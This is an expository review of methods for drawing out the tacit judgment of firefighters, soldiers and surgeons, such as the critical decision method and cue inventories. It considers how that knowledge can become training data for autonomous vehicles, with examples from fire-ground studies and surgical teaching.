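# Eliciting tacit tactical judgment from military and emergency operators to train autonomous systems

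## Tacit judgment and the signals a vehicle can learn from

Tactical judgment is the ability to decide what to do next in a changing, dangerous situation, with little time and incomplete information. Experienced operators, such as soldiers, firefighters, medics, drivers and pilots, have this ability but cannot fully put it into words, so it is called tacit. Eliciting it means drawing out what they know and recording it in a form that people or machines can learn from. Researchers first wanted this knowledge for training courses and decision aids. Designers of autonomous vehicles now want it too, because a vehicle that moves through the same places as a soldier or a medic has to make some of the same choices.

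Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle is on its way to collect a casualty. Its route planner finds a six-minute route along a track beside a stream and a nine-minute route on a paved road. An experienced sergeant, watching the map and the camera feed, rejects the track. When an engineer asks why, she says only that she doesn't like the look of it. If she is right, the engineer would like the vehicle to make the same kind of judgment about other tracks without her, but a planner can't use her answer.

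### What the sergeant knows and cannot say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already explained why. A person can know a thing by attending to it, or by relying on it while attending to something else, but not both at once. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments. A cyclist who turns full attention to the adjustments can no longer use them to ride. On this account, the sergeant attends to the track as a whole, as passable or not, and relies on features of it that she may never have looked at singly, so her difficulty is more than a lack of vocabulary.

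Polanyi also cited laboratory evidence. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but they identified the wrong syllables when questioned. In a related experiment, some subjects worked out what brought on the shocks, and they then behaved differently from those who avoided shocks without knowing how. So people can become aware of a tacit cue, but an operator who learns to name her cues may then use them somewhat differently.

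The word "tacit" covers several kinds of knowledge that call for different methods. Some knowledge is merely unspoken. Everyone in the sergeant's unit may know that the stream floods the track after two days of rain, and it does not occur to her that the engineer doesn't. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he writes that it is tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or has not realised what the other person needs to know. A good interviewer can get it out a piece at a time.

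People learn other knowledge in words, then lose the words through practice. Anderson (1981), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, followed a student through a set of geometry exercises. On the first problem that called for the side-angle-side rule for congruent triangles, the student recited the rule, lost track, checked the wording again and matched it to the diagram piece by piece. A few problems later, the student applied the rule "right off the top of my head", without reciting it. Anderson calls this change knowledge compilation. A learner starts with facts held in memory and general procedures for interpreting them. Practice combines several small steps into one larger step, then builds the facts into that step so that the learner no longer has to recall them. Anderson gives the example of a telephone number that a person knows only by dialling it. The sergeant may have learned on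 a course, years ago, to check that a vehicle has room to turn round before she commits it to a track, and she now checks without noticing.

Automated judgment is hard for interviewers to elicit. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, point out that an automated process leaves few or no intermediate steps to report. People will usually answer a question about something they never attended to, but by inferring what they must have done rather than remembering it.

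Some perceptual and motor skill may also be impossible to put into words. The sergeant can see that the ground is soft, but could not list the differences in colour, sheen and texture she relies on. Polanyi compares this to recognising a face. Any description of a friend would fit millions of other people, yet we can pick the friend out at a glance. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, calls the bodily part of such skill somatic tacit knowledge. Much of this skill may never have been verbal, even while it was being learned. Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Learning, Tacit Knowledge, Expertise Development, and Naturalistic Decision Making*, argue that people learn statistical patterns largely unconsciously in most of the tasks they do, and that tacit knowledge is the end state of this learning. If that is right, asking the sergeant to think back to her training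 might recover the check for turning room, but it will not recover how she sees soft ground.

Collins also distinguishes collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society rather than to any one member. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, and riding it through traffic takes some collective knowledge as well. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a finished product may fall short and still be acceptable. The sergeant makes this kind of judgement when she decides that a lower risk of getting stuck with a wounded person on board is worth three extra minutes. Collins holds that science could in principle spell out somatic knowledge, but he sees no foreseeable way to do the same for collective knowledge.

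All these kinds usually occur together, and Collins adds that they feel the same to the person who encounters them. The sergeant's "I don't like the look of it" could refer to the flooding, the turning room, the mud, the consequences of delay or all four, and she may have no way of telling which.

### Where the methods came from

Naturalistic decision-making is the study of how experienced people decide in real work, under time pressure and uncertainty. Much of the early funding was military. *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008) recounts that the US Army's research institute for the behavioral sciences began to fund several of the researchers in the mid-1980s, and that the US Navy took an interest after 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacker. Researchers date the field from a 1989 conference in Dayton, Ohio. According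 to *Decision Making in Aviation*, about 30 behavioral scientists discovered there that they had been struggling with the same conditions, such as ill-defined goals and high personal stakes, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The field's best-known finding is that experienced people rarely choose between options. *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (Klein, 2015) explains that they recognise the type of situation and usually adopt the first workable course that comes to mind. The field's main products have been training exercises that build up experience. The finding also means that an engineer who asks a sergeant "why did you prefer the road?" may be asking about a comparison that the sergeant never made.

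Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, judgments and strategies behind skilled work. A cue is a feature of the situation that tells the operator what is going on. Leu and Abbass (2018), in *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods*, trace these methods back to time-and-motion studies such as Frederick Taylor's of 1911, which recorded how proficient workers carried out mostly physical tasks. From the 1970s, as work became more mental, analysts needed to find out what workers were thinking as well as what they were doing. They used the results to design training, displays and other interfaces, and decision aids. One such method, the critical decision method, takes an expert back through a difficult past incident, decision by decision. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision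 Making*, a report for the US Army, list among its outputs inventories of critical cues and diagrams of how the expert's reading of the situation developed. Researchers are still adding to these methods, as in Militello's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*.

Knowledge engineering turns expert knowledge into rules or models that a computer can run. It developed around expert systems, which Shadbolt, in *Eliciting Expertise*, describes as programs meant to solve real-world problems as accurately as human experts do. For example, a rule in such a system might exclude a track if it is unpaved and it has rained for two days. Because the computer has to execute the rule, the engineer conducts the interview to get a precise statement from the expert. The foreword to Klein and MacGregor's report criticizes typical techniques for trying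 to force an expert's description into whatever representation the computer already uses.

### Formats and training signals

An elicitation format is the form an operator's knowledge is given in. A training signal is the data engineers fit a learning system to. A sergeant with one doubt about one track could supply any of the following.

| Format | What the sergeant does | Training signal it can become |
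|---|---|---|
| Account | Tells the story of an earlier evacuation that went wrong | Text, or a list of cues and events with labels |
| Rule | States that unpaved tracks are out after heavy rain | A constraint on the planner, or automatic labels for many routes |
| Demonstration | Drives the vehicle to the casualty herself | Pairs of situation and action |
| Comparison | Says which of two routes is better | Preferences between routes |
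| Correction | Takes over the controls, or redraws part of a route | The better action at the point where the vehicle went wrong |
| Explanation | Points at the ground and says "too soft" | Labels on the features that mattered to the choice |
| Answer to a scenario | Picks from fixed options in a short invented case | A choice, or an estimate of how she weighs speed against risk |

Engineers use situation-action pairs for imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's recorded actions. They use preferences more often to fit a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and then have the system search for the highest-scoring route. A correction can serve either purpose. A separate mathematical literature covers how much a learner can extract from one answer in each format.

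The sergeant has to put accounts, rules and explanations into words, but she can give demonstrations, comparisons and corrections without speaking. What she puts into words is easier to fix, though. Anderson observes that a person can tag a faulty fact as false and disregard it, whereas a faulty procedure is much harder to put right. Something similar holds for machines. An engineer can read a bad rule and delete it, but can't do the same with a bad behavior that a neural network has learned from a hundred demonstrations, because the network doesn't store that behavior as a separate line.

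Researchers can also combine formats. Ericsson and Simon mention experiments in which drivers report every traffic hazard they perceive while they drive, which yields a demonstration and an account at once. The instruction adds a task that ordinary driving does not include, because the driver must keep testing whether what she has just noticed counts as a hazard.

### Two conversions

An operator's knowledge is first converted into a record, and the record is then converted into a trained system for the vehicle. Leu and Abbass report that the psychologist Nancy Cooke divides the process into three stages: elicitation obtains data from experts, explication sorts the data, and formalisation turns them into a computational model. Other researchers in their review treat the last two stages as inseparable in practice. For tracking where knowledge is lost, the important distinction is between what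 was recorded and what the engineers then made of it.

An example from Polanyi, which he uses for another purpose, shows how a record can miss what a person relies on. Investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a man named Gold, whom they suspected of being his accomplice. Fuchs hesitated, but he recognised Gold when they showed him a film of Gold walking about. The photographs had not captured whatever Fuchs relied on. The record of a demonstration has similar gaps. It may hold the steering commands and camera images but not where the sergeant driving was looking or what the wheels sounded like on the gravel. Adding more categories to the record does not necessarily help. The British police of the time built up a suspect's likeness from a slide file of 550 facial features, and the composite was still only one clue among others.

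A record can also come from the wrong person. Klein and MacGregor warn that senior experts are often too busy for long interviews, and that less talkative ones may decline even when they are the best qualified. They also warn that organisations tend to equate expertise with rank or years of service, which are not always a good guide to performance.

Different losses occur between the record and the trained system. "Soft ground" may be recorded in the transcript but lost when an analyst enters it on a map that has only two categories, paved and unpaved. A cue can also be named in the record but too coarsely for a machine to detect it. Klein makes a related point, not meant as a criticism, about a study of how burglars and police officers judge whether a house is worth burgling. The police relied on ease of access, which the study treated as a matter of ground-floor doors and windows. Klein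 notes that access may also depend on bushes that hide the entrance, or on an upstairs window left ajar within reach of a tall and athletic burglar.

Demonstrations are ambiguous. Suppose the sergeant drives twenty routes in wet weather and avoids every track beside a stream. The data cannot show whether she was avoiding mud, water or the slope of the bank, and a system fitted to them may learn any of the three. She does not have to put her reasons into words, but the learner has to infer them. If she states rules instead, the learner has little to infer but depends entirely on what she managed to say.

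### Three tests of preservation

Preservation is how much of the operator's judgment survives conversion, and researchers can measure it in three ways.

Coverage is the share of known cues and steps that the record or the system contains. If manuals, instructors and other experts together yield twenty cues for choosing a route, and the sergeant's interviews produced twelve of them, coverage is 60 percent. In Klein and MacGregor's model of building a knowledge base, engineers similarly check whether the base is complete and consistent, and revise it if it is not. Agreement is the share of cases not used in the elicitation on which the system makes the same choice as the operator. Performance is how well the learner, whether a trainee with a handbook or a vehicle with a planner, does the job itself, measured by how many casualties it reaches, how fast, and how often it gets stuck.

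High coverage does not guarantee good performance. Polanyi notes that learning the fragments of a skill is not enough to acquire it, because the learner must also discover the knack of coordinating them. A planner could include all twenty cues without having learned how much mud outweighs three minutes of travel time. Performance can also be good when coverage is low. People in the shock experiment anticipated the shocks but, when asked, misidentified the syllables that brought them. Similarly, a network trained on the sergeant's drives might avoid soft ground even though engineers can find nothing inside it that corresponds to softness. Coverage is also a weak test of tacit knowledge because it counts only the cues that somebody has already named. A system loses no marks for missing a cue that every expert uses but none has mentioned.

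Agreement also misleads because most cases are routine. Suppose the fastest route is the right one on 95 trips out of 100. A planner that always takes the fastest route will agree with the sergeant 95 percent of the time, but it will be wrong on the five trips where her judgment was needed. Klein and MacGregor argue that expertise often shows only at the boundaries of a field, in rare problems that textbooks don't cover, so an average over ordinary cases will tend to overstate the planner's skill.

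The operator can also be wrong. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* concludes that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. The sergeant finds out within minutes whether a vehicle has bogged down, so her judgment of mud is probably good. She may seldom hear whether a rough ride made a casualty's injuries worse, so even a system that matched her perfectly on that question could be reproducing a guess.

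Disagreement does not always mean failure, either. A light tracked vehicle may be able to cross ground where the trucks the sergeant learned on would sink. It would then take the track against her judgment and reach the casualty three minutes sooner. The vehicle would score well on performance, but it would have learned very little of her judgment.

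## Interviews about past incidents

An operator who can't explain a judgment in general terms can often describe an occasion when she made it. The sergeant may remember an evacuation two years ago in which a vehicle sank to its axles, and be able to say what the ground looked like, what she expected to happen and when she began to worry. The best-known method of interviewing experts about their judgment relies on such accounts. It grew out of a study of American fire commanders, which the US Army funded as part of its work on decision aids for its staff.

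### Commanders who did not feel they were deciding

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers who direct crews and equipment at fires. The officers had 23 years of experience on average, and all had at least 12. Most described one incident that had tested them, typically from the past year. The researchers analyzed 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. They identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else.

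At 127 of the 156 decision points (81 percent), the commander recognized a familiar type of situation and did what that type called for. Commanders compared options at only 18 points (just under 12 percent), and at the remaining 11 they had to invent a response because nothing familiar fitted. The researchers had expected time pressure to narrow the choice to two options, which the commanders would then compare. This hypothesis, which they had thought radical, was too conservative. By their own estimates, the commanders made about 78 percent of the decisions in under a minute, and many insisted that they had not made a decision at all.

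Even when commanders compared options, the comparisons were simple. One chief, who had to get a firefighter into an attic, chose a ladder over the remains of a burned staircase because it was safer. No commander used the method that textbook decision analysis recommends, which is to weigh a full set of options on every relevant criterion.

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single fire. In midwinter, a huge tank ruptured at an oil pumping station and the oil caught fire. The site had no water and very little foam, and crews from six small towns had to work out who was in charge. None of them had seen anything like it. They argued over every step and spent the third day planning instead of fighting the fire. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said. The crews eventually brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and who saw immediately what to do. At least in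 this case, experienced people compared options when they faced a situation outside their experience.

The 81 percent figure depends on how the researchers counted. Officers usually couldn't name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly try, and sometimes suggested options themselves. A moment counted as a decision point if the interviewers could find two options for it. This method is bound to include many moments when an expert had only one course in mind. But the interviewers asked first about rules and comparisons, and looked for another explanation only when the officer could supply neither. So it seems safe to conclude that commanders seldom compared options, though the exact proportion is less meaningful.

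### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model to explain these results. In this model, a commander matches the situation to a prototype, which is formed from many similar incidents that have merged in memory. Recognizing the prototype gives the commander a sense of which goals are achievable, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how people normally respond. The commander considers the normal response first. The study found only three cases of an officer relying on a single earlier incident. In one of them, a chief saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen into the street, and moved the crowd back.

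Klein and MacGregor distinguish three levels of complexity. At the simplest, the commander recognizes the situation and acts, as when a chief sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor and calls for more crews. If there is a little time, the commander may first imagine carrying out the action. For example, the head of a rescue squad found a driver unconscious in a wrecked car while other firefighters shouted for hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. He noticed that the roof supports had already snapped, so he pictured his crew pushing off the roof and lifting the man out. He went through the plan again in his mind to check it, then gave the order.

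At the most complex level, the commander considers several options, but still one at a time. In one incident, a semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a sign, while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to fasten it, saw that this would endanger her and the crew, and rejected the harness. He rejected a second standard strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles from behind, and sent for one. This took less than a minute. But ladder belts are made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped out of hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized later that he could have tied a rope to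 her wrists, which he hadn't thought of because crews no longer regarded ropes as a main rescue tool.

This case shows both the speed and the weakness of the strategy. A commander who stops at the first option that seems workable will miss a better one that doesn't come to mind. A system trained to copy the commander's choices would learn to use the ladder belt.

Expectations matter as much as actions in the model, because a commander can notice when they fail. A captain led a crew into a house and sprayed the flames he could see. The water had little effect, and the room stayed unusually hot and quiet. He did not know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The captain attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer instead that heat, noise and the effect of water go together in a prototypical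 fire, and that the mismatch between them was the cue. The captain felt the heat and noticed the quiet because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. A vehicle with cameras but no microphone or heat sensor would have detected neither.

The main lesson for an engineer is to ask experts how they recognize a situation, because most of the commanders' skill lay in that recognition. Anyone could write the rule "if the roof is about to collapse, get out," but a machine can't use it unless it can tell when a roof is about to collapse.

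### How the interview works

Klein's group developed the critical decision method, an interview technique, in this study and then used it in others. It focuses on incidents that fall between the routine, which experts handle automatically, and the wholly new, in which experts are novices too. The interview usually goes as follows.

1. The interviewer and the officer choose an incident in which experience made a difference and a less experienced person might have failed. Recent incidents are preferable, and mistakes are welcome because they show what knowledge was missing.
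2. The officer tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible. Klein's group found that this made the interviewer a listener rather than an interrogator, and that officers cooperated more.
3. They construct a timeline of events together, and often a map. Going over the incident again in a different way helps the officer remember more, as it does with eyewitnesses, and it exposes gaps and contradictions.
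4. The interviewer marks the decision points and the moments at which the officer's understanding of the situation changed.
5. At each of these points, the interviewer asks about cues, goals, missing information, similar past incidents and the experience that the decision required.
6. The interviewer asks what-if questions. What would have happened if the officer had not acted? Where would a novice have gone wrong? In a study of wildland firefighters, questions about actions not taken brought out the expectations that had motivated the actions.

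The fire interviews lasted about two hours each, and the researchers spent another three to seven hours coding each incident.

The later steps can turn a simple rule into a much more detailed one. One commander had sent a hose crew through the front door of a burning house, seemingly because of the standard rule that crews should attack the heart of the fire. The interviewers asked whether anyone would have gone round the back instead. He said that too many people did because it seemed safer for the crew, but that attacking from the back drives the fire further into the house. He added that it might still be right if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if an attack from inside would endanger the neighboring buildings. He had not mentioned the rule's purpose or these exceptions when he first told the story.

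The method yields several products. A critical cue inventory lists what the expert noticed in assessing the situation. Klein's group compiled one from interviews with paramedics on how they recognize heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appear, and based a training video on it. A situation assessment record lists the cues, goals and resulting decisions at each stage of an incident. It separates new information that adds detail to the expert's goals from information that makes the expert replace them. A decision point analysis records which options were available and how the expert arrived at one, but Klein and MacGregor consider it useful mainly for basic research.

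Sometimes the stories alone are enough to decide whether to build a system. Klein's group gave short case studies of data analysts at work to a sponsor who was considering an expert system to do the same job. The project was abandoned once the sponsor understood what the analysts' skill involved.

### From a chemical fire to a list of cues

A fire chief's account of a fire at a plant that made and packaged paint thinner shows how such accounts become records. The chief heard the alarm at about 3:30 p.m. and recognized the address from a chemical fire there ten years earlier. He set out before anyone called him. When he arrived, crews were already protecting the neighboring buildings and the storage tank yard. He saw that the roof contained tar and ordered a hose line onto it.

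Next he turned to the tanks. Foam is best for smothering a chemical fire, but water is best for cooling a tank that might explode, and water ruins foam. A novice might have started with foam, or used both at once. The chief had his crews cool the tanks with water while the foam units stood by. At about 4:10 he judged the tanks cool enough and switched to foam, and his crews had the fire under control within 40 minutes. Then, at about 5:30, a routine meter reading showed that foam and flammable liquid had been draining into the basement next door, which was now in danger of exploding. He had to call back crews and equipment that had already left.

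In the format of a situation assessment record, the incident looks roughly like this.

| Stage | Cues | Goal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | Memory of the earlier fire; volume and color of the smoke; tar in the roof; hot storage tanks | Stop the fire from spreading and the tanks from exploding | Put a hose line on the roof; use water before foam |
| More detail: the tanks have cooled | Heat waves and steam above the tanks; swelling of the metal; sound of water hitting the sides; feel of the larger tanks | Put out the fire | Stop the water and start the foam |
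| Change of goal: liquid in the basement next door | Reading on the explosion meter | Prevent a second disaster | Recall crews and equipment |

The second row contains the tacit part of the judgment. The chief named several cues, but not the values at which they would change his mind. He said he knew when the tanks were cool enough, but "I couldn't tell you how to judge it", and compared it to knowing when food is done. From this list, an engineer would know to fit a robot with a thermal camera and a microphone, but not at what reading the robot should stop the water. To find out, engineers could log the temperature of the tanks when experienced chiefs give that order. They would then be using the interview to decide which measurements to collect alongside demonstrations.

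The last row, drainage, differs from the others because nobody had been watching where the liquid went. The chief himself put this down to insufficient monitoring. Drainage belongs on a list of cues for chemical fires, but it appears here only because the interview covered what went wrong as well as what he noticed at the time.

### What later interviewers found

Which cues matter depends on the work. Klein and MacGregor report that in a study of tank platoon leaders, the visible terrain was often an important cue to what the opposing force would do. One cadet took up a poor observation position because he could not sense what the other tank commanders, or the enemy, could see from theirs. That kind of cue does not correspond to any single feature of a camera image, because it requires imagining the scene from another position. By contrast, perceptual cues had little relevance in a study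 of Army and Air Force loadmasters.

Justin Okoli and co-authors have since used the method with fire commanders in the United Kingdom and Nigeria. For *Eliciting experts' knowledge in emergency response organizations*, Okoli, Weller and Watt (2014) interviewed 17 firefighters and sorted the cues they reported into five classes. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* applies a five-part scheme to interviews with 30 firefighters, 15 from each country, and lists 41 cues from 134 decision points.

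| Class of cue | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the problem | 14 | Color, texture and smell of smoke; movement of flames; vibration of the ground |
| Safety | 11 | Cracked walls; condition of the roof; gas cylinders in the building |
| Environment | 7 | Wind; slope of the street; distance to a water supply |
| Emotion | 5 | Cries for help; degree of panic in the crowd |
| Command | 4 | Rank of the officer in charge; number of fire engines present |

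About a third of these describe the fire itself, and a vehicle could sense many of them. It would have more trouble with the emotional ones. One commander said that people shouting for help as the engine pulls up are a strong sign of a serious incident, while another warned that crowds can make a small fire seem much worse than it is. Both describe the same cue, and the expert's skill is in knowing when to believe it. The command cues came mostly from British officers and reflect the rules of their service as well as the physics of fire. For example, a more senior officer has to take over once there are five engines at the scene. A machine trained on that cue in one country could learn a rule that doesn't apply in another.

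An inventory also leaves out detail from the interviews it is based on. One entry is "smoke behaviour", but in the interview a crew commander explained that if smoke comes out of an open door and is then suddenly sucked back in, the fire is short of oxygen and the crew should pull the door shut. The 1988 study has a similar example. If water is reaching the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds, and if it doesn't, the fire is probably burning somewhere else. That description gives the cue, the change to look for and how long to wait, so a programmer could write a test from it, but not from the words "smoke color". Some entries, such as the fire's potential to spread, are judgments the expert makes from other cues and can't be observed directly.

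Researchers also disagree about how often commanders follow rules. *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment* (Okoli, Watt and colleagues, 2016) classifies 65 decision points from interviews with 16 commanders. It counts 24.6 percent as standard procedure, 63.1 percent as adaptations of it and 12.3 percent as creative. One Nigerian officer, for example, chose a thin high-pressure hose for a fire whose size called for a large one, because he had seen cracks in the walls and thought the extra water might bring the building down. The 1988 researchers also had a category for procedural rules but left it empty, because they found no rule that a complete novice could safely have applied.

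These results may conflict less than they seem to. Okoli's team counted a decision as standard if the officer described it as the normal way of doing things, while Klein and colleagues asked whether the rule could work without the officer's reading of the context. The second question is more useful for programming a vehicle, because if only an expert can apply a rule, interviewers still have to elicit how the expert reads the context. Even so, the British and Nigerian interviews suggest that manuals could supply a starting point for about a quarter of decisions, and that interviewers should spend most of their time on how and when experts depart from the manuals.

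### What the interviewers could not obtain

Okoli, Weller and colleagues conclude in *Decision making strategies used by experts* that experts need help in telling others what they know. The critical decision method provides some help, but Klein and MacGregor admit that cues were particularly hard to obtain for recognition-based decisions, and easier when the officer had had time to deliberate. The method is therefore weakest on the judgments it was designed to capture, which accounted for four-fifths of the decisions in the fire study.

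Some perceptions could not be described. At a plastics factory, firefighters reported that part of the roof felt spongy. Because any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people, an officer went up to check, and he ordered everyone off. The researchers write that there is no way to describe what a spongy roof feels like, and that people learn it by walking on both spongy and solid roofs. The interview recorded the cue and what it meant, but not the ability to detect it.

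Experts also can't report what they failed to notice. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* disputes the theory that strong emotion narrows attention, because no interview supported it, including those about 12 incidents with deaths or massive losses. But an officer who missed a cue because he was upset might not know he had missed it. The 1988 accounts contain some evidence for the theory. At one house fire the crews found two children, both of whom died. The commanders said that firefighters were less motivated afterwards, and nobody located the source of the fire until an hour after the first crew arrived. One of the chiefs had also joined the rescue, which left the crews outside without enough direction.

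Later experiments have measured how much experts omit when they explain a procedure, but researchers could not do this for the incident interviews because nobody had a complete list to compare them with.

### How far to trust the accounts

All 26 officers in the fire study were experienced, so the 1988 data alone can't show that recognition distinguishes experts from novices. The researchers wanted to know how officers decided, whether or not they decided well. They mention errors of judgment in some incidents but didn't grade the decisions, so the study can't show that commanders who relied on recognition did better than those who compared options.

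It also covers only incidents that officers found memorable. The researchers reply that each incident included routine moments too, and that difficult incidents should if anything have produced more deliberation than usual. This is a good defense of their main finding but is less convincing for the cue inventories, since officers may remember a dramatic cue and forget a dull one that matters more often. Klein and MacGregor themselves warn that vivid and recent events come to mind most easily, and that people tend to think a list of prompts is more complete than it is.

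Officers may also misremember incidents. Okoli and colleagues argue that experienced officers don't easily forget incidents that challenged them, even after ten years, but a vivid memory may still be wrong, and an officer who has told a story many times may have embellished it. The 1988 interview guide suggested checking details against the fire department's incident reports, some of which include timelines. Where such records exist, or where a second officer can separately describe the same fire, it would be worth checking the account against them before using it to train a machine.

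The records also contain many of the analysts' own inferences. Klein and colleagues call their identification of decision points "largely inferential", and they estimated time pressure largely from the timelines. Coding took so long that they did not formally test whether two coders would reach the same result. Instead, a second interviewer and both principal investigators read and criticized each analysis. An explanation in these records, such as that a captain evacuated because of a mismatch between heat and noise, therefore comes partly from the captain and partly from the researchers. An engineer who uses such records as training data should separate the two.

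A more basic objection is that people may have no access to their own reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977, from laboratory studies, that people often fail to notice what influenced their behavior and make up a plausible explanation instead. Klein and his colleagues reply that these studies show only that people's reports are sometimes wrong. They asked officers to recreate what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment, rather than simply asking why they acted. When interviewers suggested options the officers might have considered, the officers firmly denied having considered them, so they were not just agreeing with the interviewer.

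This reply answers only part of the objection. An officer can usually say whether he saw white smoke, and perhaps whether a second option crossed his mind, but it is harder for him to know which of several cues made him act. The interview guide also asked how the officer had selected an option and what rule he was following, which comes close to asking why. The researchers don't rely heavily on the accounts. They describe introspection as an indirect measure with its own biases, and present their data as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model. Anyone using a cue inventory to train a vehicle could likewise treat it as a list of features to test. One test, which trainers later tried with landmine detection, is whether other people perform better after learning the cues.

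### Whose judgment is worth copying

Most studies choose their experts by position. Of the 26 officers in the 1988 study, 16 were chiefs, four were captains and six were lieutenants, and some fire departments decided whom the researchers could see. Okoli and colleagues required rank, experience commanding at real fires and nomination by peers, to verify expertise rather than assume it. But neither rank nor nomination is a record of results, and colleagues may nominate people they like. Six of the 16 participants in Okoli's study had only eight years of service, too few to have been included in the sample that Klein's group interviewed.

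Klein and MacGregor suggest comparing experts by what they take into account. On this view, one person is more expert than another if she is sensitive to every factor that affects the other's judgment and to additional ones, or if she knows when a factor stops mattering. Experts sometimes rank each other this way by trading real and hypothetical problems. But they may be unwilling to disagree openly, so an interviewer would do better to give each of them the same problems in private.

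Expertise is also specific to a type of situation. The crews at the pumping station fire had experience with other fires, but the researchers do not count them as experts on that kind. Interviewers who want to learn how to judge wet tracks should therefore look for people of any rank who have driven on many of them and found out what happened.

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, a predictable environment and a chance to learn it, lead to the same advice. Much of firefighting meets both. Water on the heart of a fire changes the color of the smoke within a minute, and a commander who has seen this hundreds of times is probably right to worry when the color doesn't change. But when he orders an evacuation and the building stays up, he may never learn whether his crew could have stayed.

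Even frequent feedback can be misleading if serious cases are rare. In the gas leak incident, a captain explained that reports of a gas smell are so common, and generally so minor, that "you finish your sip of coffee" before setting out. Most of the crew underrated the danger that night. The captain took it more seriously because he had been through several bad leaks, but he still hesitated to break into an empty house near the leak and sent people to look for a key. His crews eventually forced their way in and evacuated the area before the house exploded, and nobody was seriously hurt. He said afterwards that he had delayed because he resisted seeing the incident as the worst case. A system trained on typical responses to gas calls would learn to respond without urgency.

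Some dangers are so rare that a firefighter is unlikely to see them more than once in a career. One is a backdraft, in which trapped gases explode when air reaches them. One officer recognized the signs in a smoke-filled hallway and shouted to his men to get out, but the hallway exploded before they all could. His description of the smoke lifting, clearing and then coming down again is valuable, but its authority comes more from its agreement with what is known about fire than from his intuition, which he had little chance to practice.

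Combat often meets neither condition. Klein and MacGregor list high-risk combat missions among tasks that a person may perform only once, with no chance to correct mistakes. The enemy also has reason to make the environment misleading. Klein and MacGregor describe a commander who sees some of the enemy activities that preceded an earlier attack. He ignores what else they could mean, so he reacts to an attack that isn't coming. Asking more commanders would not help much if they had all learned from a handful of combat events.

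A soldier's knowledge of combat can be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others. A sergeant could be an excellent source on whether a muddy track will bear a vehicle, because mud behaves the same way whether or not an enemy is nearby, but a poor source on whether anyone is watching the track. An interviewer can check how reliable each judgment is by asking the sergeant how many times she has made it and how soon she found out when she was wrong.

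## What experts leave out when they explain

Omissions are easier to measure in surgery than in firefighting. An operation has a beginning and an end, its steps come in roughly the same order each time, and several surgeons know how to do it. Researchers can therefore list the steps and count how many a surgeon mentions.

### Surgeons teaching a procedure

Much of the evidence comes from the University of Southern California. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers there videotaped three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis. They also interviewed three more surgeons and compiled a "gold standard" list of 46 steps.

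| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

Altogether, the experts mentioned about 18 of the 46 steps (40 percent) while teaching. They usually mentioned an action without explaining it, and they described how to do only 13 percent of the actions on the list.

At the start of the interviews, the experts described the operation unaided and covered an average of 44 percent of the list, hardly more than in their teaching. The interviewers' prompts raised the average to 66 percent, from about 20 steps to about 31, which still left out a third of the list. (A later review, *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, gives the gain as 22 percent more steps, but it is 22 percentage points, or about 50 percent more steps.) Some of the gain may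 have come from going over the operation a second time, since the prompts always followed the unaided description.

A teacher might leave things out on purpose, to avoid overloading a beginner. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) tried to rule this out in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* by asking three colorectal surgeons, all recognized in their department as outstanding teachers, to think out loud while teaching a colonoscopy and to describe every step and decision. The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61 percent of the 26 essential steps, explained how to do 50 percent of them, and described 43 percent of the decision points. The other two mentioned about half the steps, explained fewer than a third, and described 25 and 38 percent of the decision points.

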